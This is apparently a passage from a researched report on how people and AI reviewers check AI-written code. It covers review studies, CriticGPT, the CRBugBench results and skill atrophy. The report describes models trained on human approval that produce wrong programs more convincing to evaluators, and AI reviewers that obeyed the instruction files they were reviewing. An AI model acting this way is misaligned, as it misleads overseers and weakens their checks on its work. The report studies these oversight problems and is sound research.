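Records of actual reviews show a similar pattern, though most of the differences are smaller. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code, a modest difference similar to the one in comments at He and colleagues' company. LeadDev, a trade publication for engineering managers, reported on a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at an unnamed technology company that found a much larger gap. AI-generated changes there drew 1.39 times as many comments and 1.92 times as many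 blocking threads, which are objections that hold up a change.

More objections could mean that reviewers are stricter with AI, or that there is more to object to in the code. These figures count only what reviewers wrote, so they leave out the faults reviewers missed and can't show how carefully people read the changes they approved without comment.

People can also be less critical when working with an AI assistant. Saarland University (2025) described a study in which programmers working with an AI assistant were more likely than those paired with another person to accept suggestions without evaluating them critically, because they assumed the code would work. In an experiment on security-related programming by Perry and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues also summarise, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure.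 Both studies concern writing code with AI, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewing a finished pull request.

Reviewers can hold the strict standards in the survey and still accept code uncritically, because a rule to block approval whenever a doubt remains protects a project only if the reviewer has a doubt. A reviewer who never considers that a voucher could be worth more than the order will approve the voucher change, however strict their standards.

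### Why wrong code can look right

Many of the signs that reviewers use to judge human work are less informative in AI-written code. Neat formatting, sensible names and clear comments take a person effort, so they suggest that the author was careful, but a language model can produce them just as easily for code that is wrong. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-generated JavaScript solutions, some with explanatory comments and some without, then measured how closely the programmers' own submissions resembled the AI's solutions. The comments influenced how much of the code people adopted, regardless of their expertise. Agarwal and colleagues point to other studies in which people judged code by its readability, its plausibility or whether it passed tests, rather than by whether it was correct.

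In the survey, 158 respondents said that AI-written pull requests were harder to approve than human-written ones and explained why. Of these, 29 per cent mentioned code that looks convincing but contains a mistake, and 16 per cent mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations.

Tests mislead most easily when the same person or agent wrote both the code and the tests, because both can be based on the same mistaken assumptions, as with the voucher test. Humans make this mistake too, but an agent can add a dozen such tests in a minute, and the long list of passes looks like thorough checking. A reviewer can find the gap only by asking which cases the tests leave out, which takes about as much thought as finding the fault without tests.

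Reviewers also lose the chance to ask the author what the code is for. Strange code from a colleague often has a reason, such as a customer's special contract or an old bug that the author remembers. One game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said that if a person had written something oddly complex, "there's probably a reason behind it", but that the same oddity from an AI looked suspicious. The person who prompted the agent may know no more than the reviewer about why the code was written that way. Half of the survey's respondents said they ask this person for clarification when checking difficult logic, while 71 per cent ask the author of human-written code. Respondents were also twice as likely to halt a review of AI-written code because it was unclear who owned the change (29.3 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for human-written code).

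Written explanations only partly fill this gap. Agarwal and colleagues cite a finding that the messages attached to AI-written changes describe what changed better than why. A reviewer can ask the agent for its reasons, but then has to judge whether the answer is true. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper based on the same survey, distinguishes between whether a change is correct and whether it is reviewable, meaning that it comes with enough context, evidence and human involvement for someone to check it productively. A correct change can be nearly impossible to review if nobody can explain it.

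Among people who found AI-written pull requests harder to approve, the most common complaint was missing knowledge of the project, which 40.5 per cent cited. An agent may write sound code that conflicts with a rule only long-standing colleagues know, such as the shop's habit of treating negative charges as refunds. According to LeadDev, the root cause of the extra objections at the large technology company was a lack of context about the codebase, which better models won't necessarily fix. Some of that context may not be written down where an agent can read it.

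The reviewer may lack the same knowledge without realising it. Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programming without AI naturally tests understanding, because someone who doesn't understand unfamiliar code will usually fail to change it. A reviewer of an AI-generated change that has already passed its tests faces no such check, and may approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Reviewers of human-written pull requests have always faced this risk, but the author at least had to get the code working, whereas with an agent's pull request, nobody involved may have understood the code.

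Training can make wrong code even more convincing. AI companies have long trained language models partly on human approval. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Evaluators who can't tell a correct program from a convincing wrong one will reward both. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that training on human approval had made a model's wrong programs more convincing to the people evaluating them. Models from that time are now far out of date, and developers also train coding models on whether their programs pass automated tests, which a persuasive style can't influence. But a test covers only what its author thought to check. For everything else, such as whether a voucher should ever pay out cash, training on human approval still rewards an overlooked mistake as much as a correct answer.

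## Can AI reviewers make up for what people miss?

CriticGPT is a language model that reads code written by ChatGPT and comments on the mistakes it finds. OpenAI built it to help the evaluators described above, who can mistake a convincing wrong program for a correct one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) presented their work as the first demonstration that a simple scalable oversight method helps people find more problems in an AI assistant's answers to real requests. Earlier trials, like the one with exam questions and long stories, had mostly used multiple-choice tests.

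### Training a critic on planted bugs

Training a critic on human approval could backfire in the same way as training a programmer on it, because the critic might learn to write criticism that merely sounds right. To address this, OpenAI had contractors plant a subtle bug in ChatGPT's code and describe it as if they had caught it in review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was best.

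CriticGPT also found mistakes nobody had planted. In one case, ChatGPT was asked for a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether a file's full path began with those characters, so a file in a folder called "/safedir_old" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed out the problem and suggested a safer test.

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about fifty minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a person's 63 per cent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors fell behind mainly because they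 wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know particular Python libraries. They also say better human reviewers surely exist.

When contractors started from a CriticGPT critique, their final version covered more of the serious problems than critiques by people working alone. It contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques but was no more complete. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so the AI found most of the faults and people mostly removed false alarms.

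False alarms were a persistent problem. CriticGPT chose its final critique from 28 candidates, and a setting controlled how strongly it favoured critiques that listed more problems. Raising this setting made CriticGPT catch more real bugs but also report more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance between the two was best for training.

### When is a comment worth making?

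CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not see the rest of a program. It might have detected that the voucher calculation can go below zero, but not that the shop's payment module pays out negative charges. OpenAI's later reviewer, which the company uses every day, can search the whole codebase and run code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 model these abilities, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines. Training the model specifically for code review improved its reviews further.

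They also deliberately accepted a lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. In their account, a comment is worth making when this quantity is positive:

**P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm**

Suppose the AI reviewer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the voucher change lets customers withdraw cash. Fixing that after release would take 300 minutes, checking the comment takes 15, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to 20 more minutes through distraction and lost trust. The expected benefit of commenting is 0.6 × 300 − 15 − 0.4 × 20 = 157 minutes, so the reviewer should comment. At a 5 per cent chance, the result is minus 19 minutes, so it should not. With these invented figures, the break-even point is about 11 per cent. For a comment on a spelling mistake, which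 would save five minutes and take one to check, the break-even point is 84 per cent if a false alarm does the same harm.

A reviewer that follows this rule will sometimes leave a possible fault unreported. How often it should do so depends on how much harm the fault could cause. If the fault might be sabotage or could expose millions of customers' data, the reviewer should report it even when the evidence is weak. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms in the automated checks that OpenAI uses while training coding models, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there and no developer has to read the false alarms.

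Authors changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the deployed reviewer's comments. This suggests that many of the comments were useful, but it doesn't measure their accuracy, because an author may make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken comment or wrongly dismiss a correct one, as Trębacz herself did. Nor does it measure how many faults the reviewer missed. Kobie's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* cites the company's report that engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of its own reviewer's findings as incorrect. But engineers who ignore a mistaken comment may not bother to mark it.

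### What AI reviewers catch when the bugs are known

Measuring a catch rate requires bugs that are already confirmed. Yang and colleagues turned the bug records described in the first section into a test called CRBugBench. For bugs discovered after a merge, they started from the pull request that fixed the bug and searched the version history for the change that had last touched the repaired lines. In the voucher case, the repair would alter the line that subtracts the voucher's value, and the history would lead back to the pull request that added it. This method can identify the wrong change, such as one that only tidied the line, so they used an AI model to filter out doubtful matches. They checked 40 of the final bugs by hand, including some that reviewers had caught before a merge, and judged 37 to be valid.

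The public part of the test has 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, half with bugs that people caught before merging and half with bugs that people found only later. An AI reviewer gets the codebase as it was at the time, without internet access or later history, and isn't told that there is a bug. It succeeds if one of its five most serious findings matches the known bug.

The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9 per cent of the bugs. It caught 79.6 per cent of those that people had found before the merge and 64.2 per cent of those they had found only afterwards. A review took about ten minutes and cost roughly three dollars. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7 per cent of the bugs.

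The 64.2 per cent figure is the most direct evidence on whether AI can catch what people miss, because these bugs got through the original process. In this sample, AI reviewers would have caught most of them. However, the test does not measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six findings per pull request and was scored only on whether one of them matched the known bug. The others may be real bugs that nobody recorded, trivial complaints or mistakes.

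Yang and colleagues also tested the models on 800 pull requests from two very large private codebases at one company, where performance was up to 25.5 per cent lower than on public code. Only 22.8 per cent of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1 per cent of the public ones, but that difference accounted for only about a fifth of the drop in performance. The private code also required more specialised knowledge, and it could not have been in the models' training data. The voucher fault is more like the typical private bug than the typical public one.

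Across the six strongest models, AI reviewers opened the file with the fault in 95.6 per cent of runs but diagnosed the fault in only 56.2 per cent. Running the code made up only about 8 per cent of their actions. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Human reviewers can also trust an author's description of what the code does, and an AI reviewer can do so even after reading every file in a project.

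### Why the same reviewers miss most human objections

AI reviewers did far worse in a study of a different kind of pull request. Many projects now contain instruction files, which tell coding agents in ordinary language which commands to run and which rules to follow. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 objections that human reviewers had raised to changes in these files. They removed the few objections that were wrong, then gave the same changes, with the full codebase, to three AI reviewers. The best found 3.9 per cent of the objections, the next 3.2 and the worst 1.3. Together they found 6.9 per cent.

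The worst result came from OpenAI's Codex reviewer running GPT-5.5. On the public part of CRBugBench, a reviewer using the same model caught about 56 per cent of the bugs. The software around the model and its settings differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of the large gap.

Yang, He and Zhou attribute it to having no independent way to settle whether an instruction is right. A reviewer can run code to find out whether it returns the correct amount. No test can determine whether a project needs a particular rule, whether an important rule is missing or whether the maintainers want agents to use a certain feature. About a third of the human objections in the test concerned something missing. Another 146 concerned content too trivial to include, and the three AI reviewers together raised one of those.

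In the gift-voucher change, an AI reviewer could show that the charge can go below zero. It would find it harder to object that the unspent 5 should stay on the voucher, or that the shop shouldn't offer vouchers when its accountants can't record them.

But this doesn't explain the whole gap, because the AI reviewers also did badly on objections they could have checked. They raised at most 9 of the 134 objections (about 7 per cent) about commands or links that wouldn't work. This may be partly because they weren't looking for such problems. Nearly a third of the Codex reviews were under 600 characters long and dismissed the change without discussing the instructions. Products built to find serious bugs in code may review text files only briefly.

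The two tests also count different things. CRBugBench includes only confirmed bugs and leaves out comments about style, naming and design. The instruction-file study includes nearly everything human reviewers objected to, and an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a valid problem that the humans missed. A third test, c-CRAB, which both papers discuss, falls between the two. It converts human comments on code into tests, then checks whether another agent using the AI's review can repair the code so that it passes them.

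| What the AI reviewer had to find | Share found |
|---|---|
| Bugs in public code that people caught before merging | 79.6% (best reviewer) |
| Bugs in public code that people found after merging | 64.2% (best reviewer) |
| Problems behind human comments on code (c-CRAB) | 20–32% (single reviewers) |
| Human objections to instruction files | 1.3–3.9% (single reviewers) |

The tests used different models, so the table can't show how much each factor contributes. Still, much of the drop occurs between the second and third rows, before instruction files are introduced. When AI reviewers are measured against everything human reviewers chose to comment on, they find less than half of it, even for code.

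CRBugBench shows a smaller difference of the same kind. Compared with AI reviewers, people were relatively better at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain and relatively worse at catching severe bugs. Code review is meant to catch more than bugs, so a team that replaced its human reviewers with AI might have fewer crashes but find its code harder to change each year.

### Faults that had already passed human review

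Companies can also run an AI reviewer over past changes to see what it would have found. Anthropic did this for the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Expert engineers had missed all of these bugs, so a third is a considerable gain from a check that runs on every change, though about two thirds would still have got past both the engineers and the AI. The figure is lower than the 64.2 per cent on CRBugBench, but the bugs and the reviewers differed, and the published summary doesn't include the number of false alarms.

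AI reviewers sometimes catch faults that a human reviewer would have had little reason to look for. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a change to TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, in which the AI reviewer found an older bug in neighbouring code that was silently wiping stored encryption keys. People reading a pull request usually concentrate on the changed lines, while an AI reviewer can look further because it doesn't get tired. The example comes from the company selling the product, so it shows that the reviewer can find such bugs but not how often it does.

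The most consequential recent case involved code already in use. On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. OpenAI said AI had found them before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. A researcher at the security company Calif reported the flaws on 11 August after AI-assisted reviews, and OpenAI and two other security companies found them in their own audits.

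People had not entirely missed these flaws, though. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that one flaw's history goes back to an outside security audit in 2024. The PHP security team discussed possible repairs, but each one risked breaking other software or causing new problems. Nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy. Work stalled and restarted for months. When the reports in August made the full danger clear, the repair became the team's top priority.

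For that flaw, the new reviews mainly helped by showing how serious a known weakness was. The other obstacle was that very few people could judge the possible repairs, and a better AI reviewer would not have changed that. If AI audits find many more such flaws, those people will have more decisions to make.

### What happens when people read the AI's review

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer would together have caught 82.1 per cent of the public bugs on CRBugBench. This figure is the sum of two separate results. By design, people had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the AI reviewer caught 64.2 per cent of the other half, which adds about 32 percentage points. The calculation assumes that people would still have caught all the bugs in their half if an AI reviewer had gone first.

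Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, give reason to doubt that assumption. They planted problems in small programs and had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, carry out 72 reviews. Developers worked alone in a third of the reviews, started from a GPT-4 review in another third, and started from a review listing every planted problem in the rest. The researchers presented this complete list as AI-written.

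Developers working alone found a median of 50 per cent of the planted problems. Those who started from GPT-4's review also found 50 per cent, even though the review already contained an average of 42 per cent. If they had found half of what GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 71 per cent, though that benchmark is optimistic because the problems GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too. The developers with GPT-4's review mostly focused on the parts of the code it had commented on. They reported more minor issues than developers working alone but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

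The developers with the complete list kept nearly all of it, so they found almost every planted problem. They didn't save time either, because they still had to check each comment against the code. In both groups, the final result depended mostly on the quality of the AI's review, as it did when contractors worked with CriticGPT. People rejected some wrong comments but added little that the AI had missed.

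GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a stronger AI reviewer would give people a better starting point. But the narrowing of attention could then matter even more, because the remaining faults would be those the AI had missed, and a reviewer who follows its comments has no reason to look elsewhere. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after people have written their own. Developers may not like waiting for them. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers generally preferred a tool that presented an AI review at the start to one that waited for their questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

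### When the author and the reviewer share blind spots

A second reviewer helps only by catching faults the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer catches 70 of every 100 faults. If their misses are unrelated, 9 faults get past both, but if they miss exactly the same faults, 30 do. An AI that writes code may already have corrected the mistakes it can detect. The faults left in its code will then tend to be ones it can't detect, and a reviewer built on the same model may miss them too.

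OpenAI's coding agent and its reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 46 per cent of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by the agent, compared with 53 per cent on human-written ones. In a separate test of checking effort, the reviewer found a smaller share of known problems in the agent's code than in people's. Both differences could come from blind spots the agent and reviewer share, or from differences in the code itself. CRBugBench can't show which explanation is right, because its pull requests go back to 2015 and many predate coding agents. Its 71.9 per cent figure therefore partly measures how well AI finds people's mistakes.

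Using a reviewer from another company might help, but models from different companies can still make the same errors. One instruction file correctly named Java 21 as the latest version with long-term support. Claude and Codex both recommended changing it to Java 25, so a second opinion from the other company's model would have confirmed the mistake. Yang, He and Zhou call Java 25 an invented version, but it became a long-term support release in September 2025, so both models may have applied later knowledge to an older change.

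On CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues merged reviews from three runs of one OpenAI model and compared them with merged reviews from three different models, one of them Anthropic's. The single-model reviews caught about 61 per cent of the bugs and the mixed-model reviews about 60. The models didn't all miss the same bugs, since newer ones sometimes missed bugs that older ones had caught. But mixing models didn't measurably help in this test, perhaps because the agent that merged the reviews discarded some of the extra findings.

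Instruction files create a more direct dependence between the agent that writes the code and the agent that checks it, because a bad rule can influence both. An AI reviewer may load the file it is reviewing as its own instructions, and in several cases reviewers obeyed the rules they were supposed to judge.

Shared blind spots are hard to detect from the reviewer's own records. Trębacz and colleagues watch for them by comparing how often the reviewer makes useful findings in AI-written and human-written code, and so far they consider it similarly effective on both. If it began to find fewer problems in AI-written code, the code might have improved, or the reviewer might have stopped noticing the code's faults. To tell which, someone would need to find the faults another way, such as waiting for them to cause trouble or asking a person who can still read the code.

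## Does relying on AI wear down the skills that review needs?

When the AI that writes code and the AI that reviews it miss the same kinds of fault, a team needs someone who can find those faults without AI help. Many developers and researchers worry that heavy use of AI will leave fewer people who can do this. That worry covers four separate losses, and writers often cite evidence of one as if it were evidence of another.

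At the voucher shop, a junior developer who has always asked an agent to find bugs may never learn to find them alone. A senior developer who found bugs for ten years and then delegated the job for three may have become slower and miss more because the skill has faded, which is called skill atrophy. Another developer may be as skilled as ever but lack knowledge of one particular system. They may not know that the payment module pays out negative charges, because agents now make all the changes to that module and nobody reads them closely. Someone with all the necessary skill and knowledge may still approve the voucher change because their attention has lapsed after 200 harmless changes in a row.

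Some of these losses take much longer to repair than others. A warning can restore attention within minutes, as it did for some of the people who rechecked the holiday code. Learning how one system works may take weeks, and learning to find faults in unfamiliar code usually takes years.

### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that automation wears down people's skills is much older than coding agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which focuses on industrial plants and includes some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argued that designers who see the human operator as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

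Taking over a process requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet operators usually take over when something is wrong with the process, so they need more skill than normal.

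It also requires knowledge. People can quickly recall only what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether an action worked. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who must act as soon as an alarm sounds has no time for that.

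Even highly motivated people cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge thought another problem was more serious. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it, which she called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't follow its reasoning as it happens and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. And if human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it is unclear why the operator should overrule the computer when they disagree.

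Code review is more forgiving than running a chemical process in one respect, because a pull request waits while the reviewer thinks. A reviewer who has lost touch with the payment module can spend an hour reading it before deciding, if they are given the time. The rest of Bainbridge's argument applies fairly directly. Most of the senior developers who now review agents' code learned their trade by writing code themselves, so they are in the position of her former manual operators. If she was right, today's reviewers' catch rates are a poor guide to how well people who learn the job with agents from the start will review.

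Casner, Geven and colleagues later tested part of this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They had 16 experienced pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation, and asked them what they were thinking about as they flew. The pilots' manual control and instrument scanning held up well, even among those who said they seldom practised. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that some of their cognitive skills had weakened, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The aviation news service AIN (2014) adds that weakened cognitive skills were more common among pilots who relied on the computers and let their minds wander.

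The study covered only sixteen pilots, and some may have relied on the computers because their skills were already weaker. Not every study is as reassuring about manual flying. Medical researchers have cited Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) as evidence that too much automation weakened pilots' manual skills. But finding a fault in code is much more like working out where the aircraft is than holding it steady. If programmers are like Casner's pilots, they could still type code fluently long after becoming worse at reviewing it.

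### Learning a library with and without an assistant

The best experiment on AI and programming skill tested people learning something new. In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. All had used Python at least once a week for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with it. One group had an AI assistant that could see their code and would write a correct solution if asked, and the other group worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on ideas they had used minutes earlier. The quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which Anthropic considered the most important skills for overseeing AI-written code.

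The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. The group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Anthropic suspects that this taught them debugging. The group with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Researchers then watched screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

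| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
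| Relied on it to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, so having an assistant did not by itself prevent learning. The two top scorers worked almost exactly like the people who left everything to the AI, but they also asked follow-up questions. However, these groups are tiny, and people chose how to work. Those who asked good questions may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The people who relied on the AI for debugging were also the slowest, so some of them may have done so because they were struggling.

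This trial measured whether people learn less when an AI does the work. Nobody in it knew Trio beforehand, so it can't show whether experts lose skills they already have. Other papers blur this distinction between learning less and losing skill. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, discusses Anthropic's findings under the heading of skill atrophy, next to a study of 1,032 university students. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites a 17 per cent drop in comprehension scores as a sign that core engineering abilities are eroding. It adds that developers who delegated everything showed the steepest decline in skill formation, although in Anthropic's breakdown the people who relied on the AI for debugging did worse than those who delegated everything. Anthropic is more careful, noting that a quiz taken straight after a task may not predict long-term skill.

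If the effect does last, its consequences for review would appear slowly, as experienced reviewers retire and people who learned less replace them. There may also be fewer replacements. *Vibe Coding* warns that organisations that stop hiring junior developers now will have no senior ones in five to ten years. This forecast does not depend on AI affecting how well people learn.

### What engineers say has changed

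Most of the evidence on working engineers is self-reported. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they reported using Claude in 59 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it.

Some engineers feared that their skills were atrophying as they delegated more, and others that they were learning less about the systems they work on. One explained that someone who debugs a hard problem alone reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, but meanwhile is "building a model of how the system works". Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer learns much less this way. Another engineer used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asks the AI how to use it, and has noticed having to look up things they could once recall instantly in conversation.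 *Agents That Teach* calls this kind of learning "incidental" and the resulting shortfall "knowledge debt".

A developer at the shop looking for the cause of a wrong sales total might have come across the unrelated rule about negative charges, and knowing that rule would have helped a year later in reviewing the voucher change. Knowledge of this kind also spreads when colleagues ask each other questions. Anthropic's staff said they now took many of those questions to Claude first. One senior engineer was sad that junior people came by less often, but acknowledged that they now got better answers and learned faster.

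Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may fade if people overuse AI. One engineer worried less about losing those skills for their own sake than about no longer being able to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", as a very talented junior might, that only an experienced person would have recognised as a problem. A senior colleague felt fairly safe because they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like. They had learned that by doing software engineering the hard way, and thought someone earlier in their career would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

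Several engineers disagreed. One said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third was certain that their skills were atrophying but didn't mind, since "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". Another rejected the idea of getting rusty, saying it makes sense only if programming will some day go back to how it was.

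Nobody tested these engineers, so it is impossible to tell whose self-assessments were accurate. They volunteered and answered to their employer under their own names, and people with strong views were probably more likely to respond. The models they used, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

Two surveys published in 2026 covered daily work more systematically. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again, with a few others, in April 2025. In the second round, 82 per cent said they spent less time writing code when using AI. Of six activities, only reviewing took more time on average, and the increase was slight. Over the six months, the balance shifted from creating work towards checking it, although the change in reviewing alone could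 be due to chance.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) surveyed 48 people, mostly software engineers, between June and September 2026. Each rated their agreement with 26 statements from 1 to 5, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. Average agreement with "I use a debugger to step through code line by line" was 3.92 without AI and 2.69 with it. Agreement also fell for searching documentation or forums, from 4.19 to 2.46, and for talking through problems with colleagues, from 4.00 to 3.06. People agreed more strongly that they lose track of what a piece of code is supposed to do when using AI. Ratings for finding and fixing bugs hardly changed, so respondents felt they were still dealing with bugs while doing fewer of the things that teach a person how a system works.

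The differences were larger among people with at least five years' experience, who had more old habits to give up. All the answers were self-reported, and seeing both versions of a question together may have led people to exaggerate the contrast. The answers show which kinds of practice have become rarer, but not whether anyone has become worse at finding faults.

### The nearest measurement of experts

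No published study appears to have tested how well experienced developers find faults without AI, before and after they have used it for a long time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), the research group METR compared how fast developers worked with and without AI, and raised the possibility that their unaided skills could decline. This would make AI appear to speed them up more, because they would work more slowly without it. METR did not measure whether such a decline was happening.

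The closest measurement comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors there worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers first compared only unaided examinations, from the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

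They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. Allowing for chance, the true drop could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 with the AI-assisted ones included. Tired or hurried doctors may find less. New equipment also tends to bring new routines, which the study didn't measure. Osmani also doubted that people with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three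 months. Budzyń and colleagues list the workload among the study's limitations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists.

Another reason for caution is that the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients on days with AI, also below the 28.4 per cent found before AI was introduced. If the doctors had lost only the ability to work unaided, we would expect the AI to make up for it. A heavier workload, patients with fewer adenomas, or a loss of vigilance that the AI only partly offset would each have lowered detection on days with and without AI. The study can't separate these explanations.

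*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between late 2021 and mid-2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori helped run both studies. The Norwegian team counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, not confirmed adenomas, so only comparisons within a row of this table are fair.

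| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI switched on | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (between AI days) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after AI was gone) |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after AI was gone) |

None of the Norwegian doctors' unaided results changed significantly after the period with AI. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors nearly disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each examination. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp to a slight rise, so a modest loss remains possible.

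The last column may explain why the studies disagree. The Polish doctors did their unaided work between days with AI, while the Norwegians did theirs after the AI had gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and fade once the AI is no longer there. In that case, the Polish doctors probably hadn't lost any skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around every polyp may search the bowel wall less actively the next day, even without AI. This explanation fits an earlier finding by Troya and colleagues that doctors' eyes travel a shorter distance across the screen when AI is helping them. The Polish result would then be evidence of lapses in attention, and only weak evidence that expertise fades.

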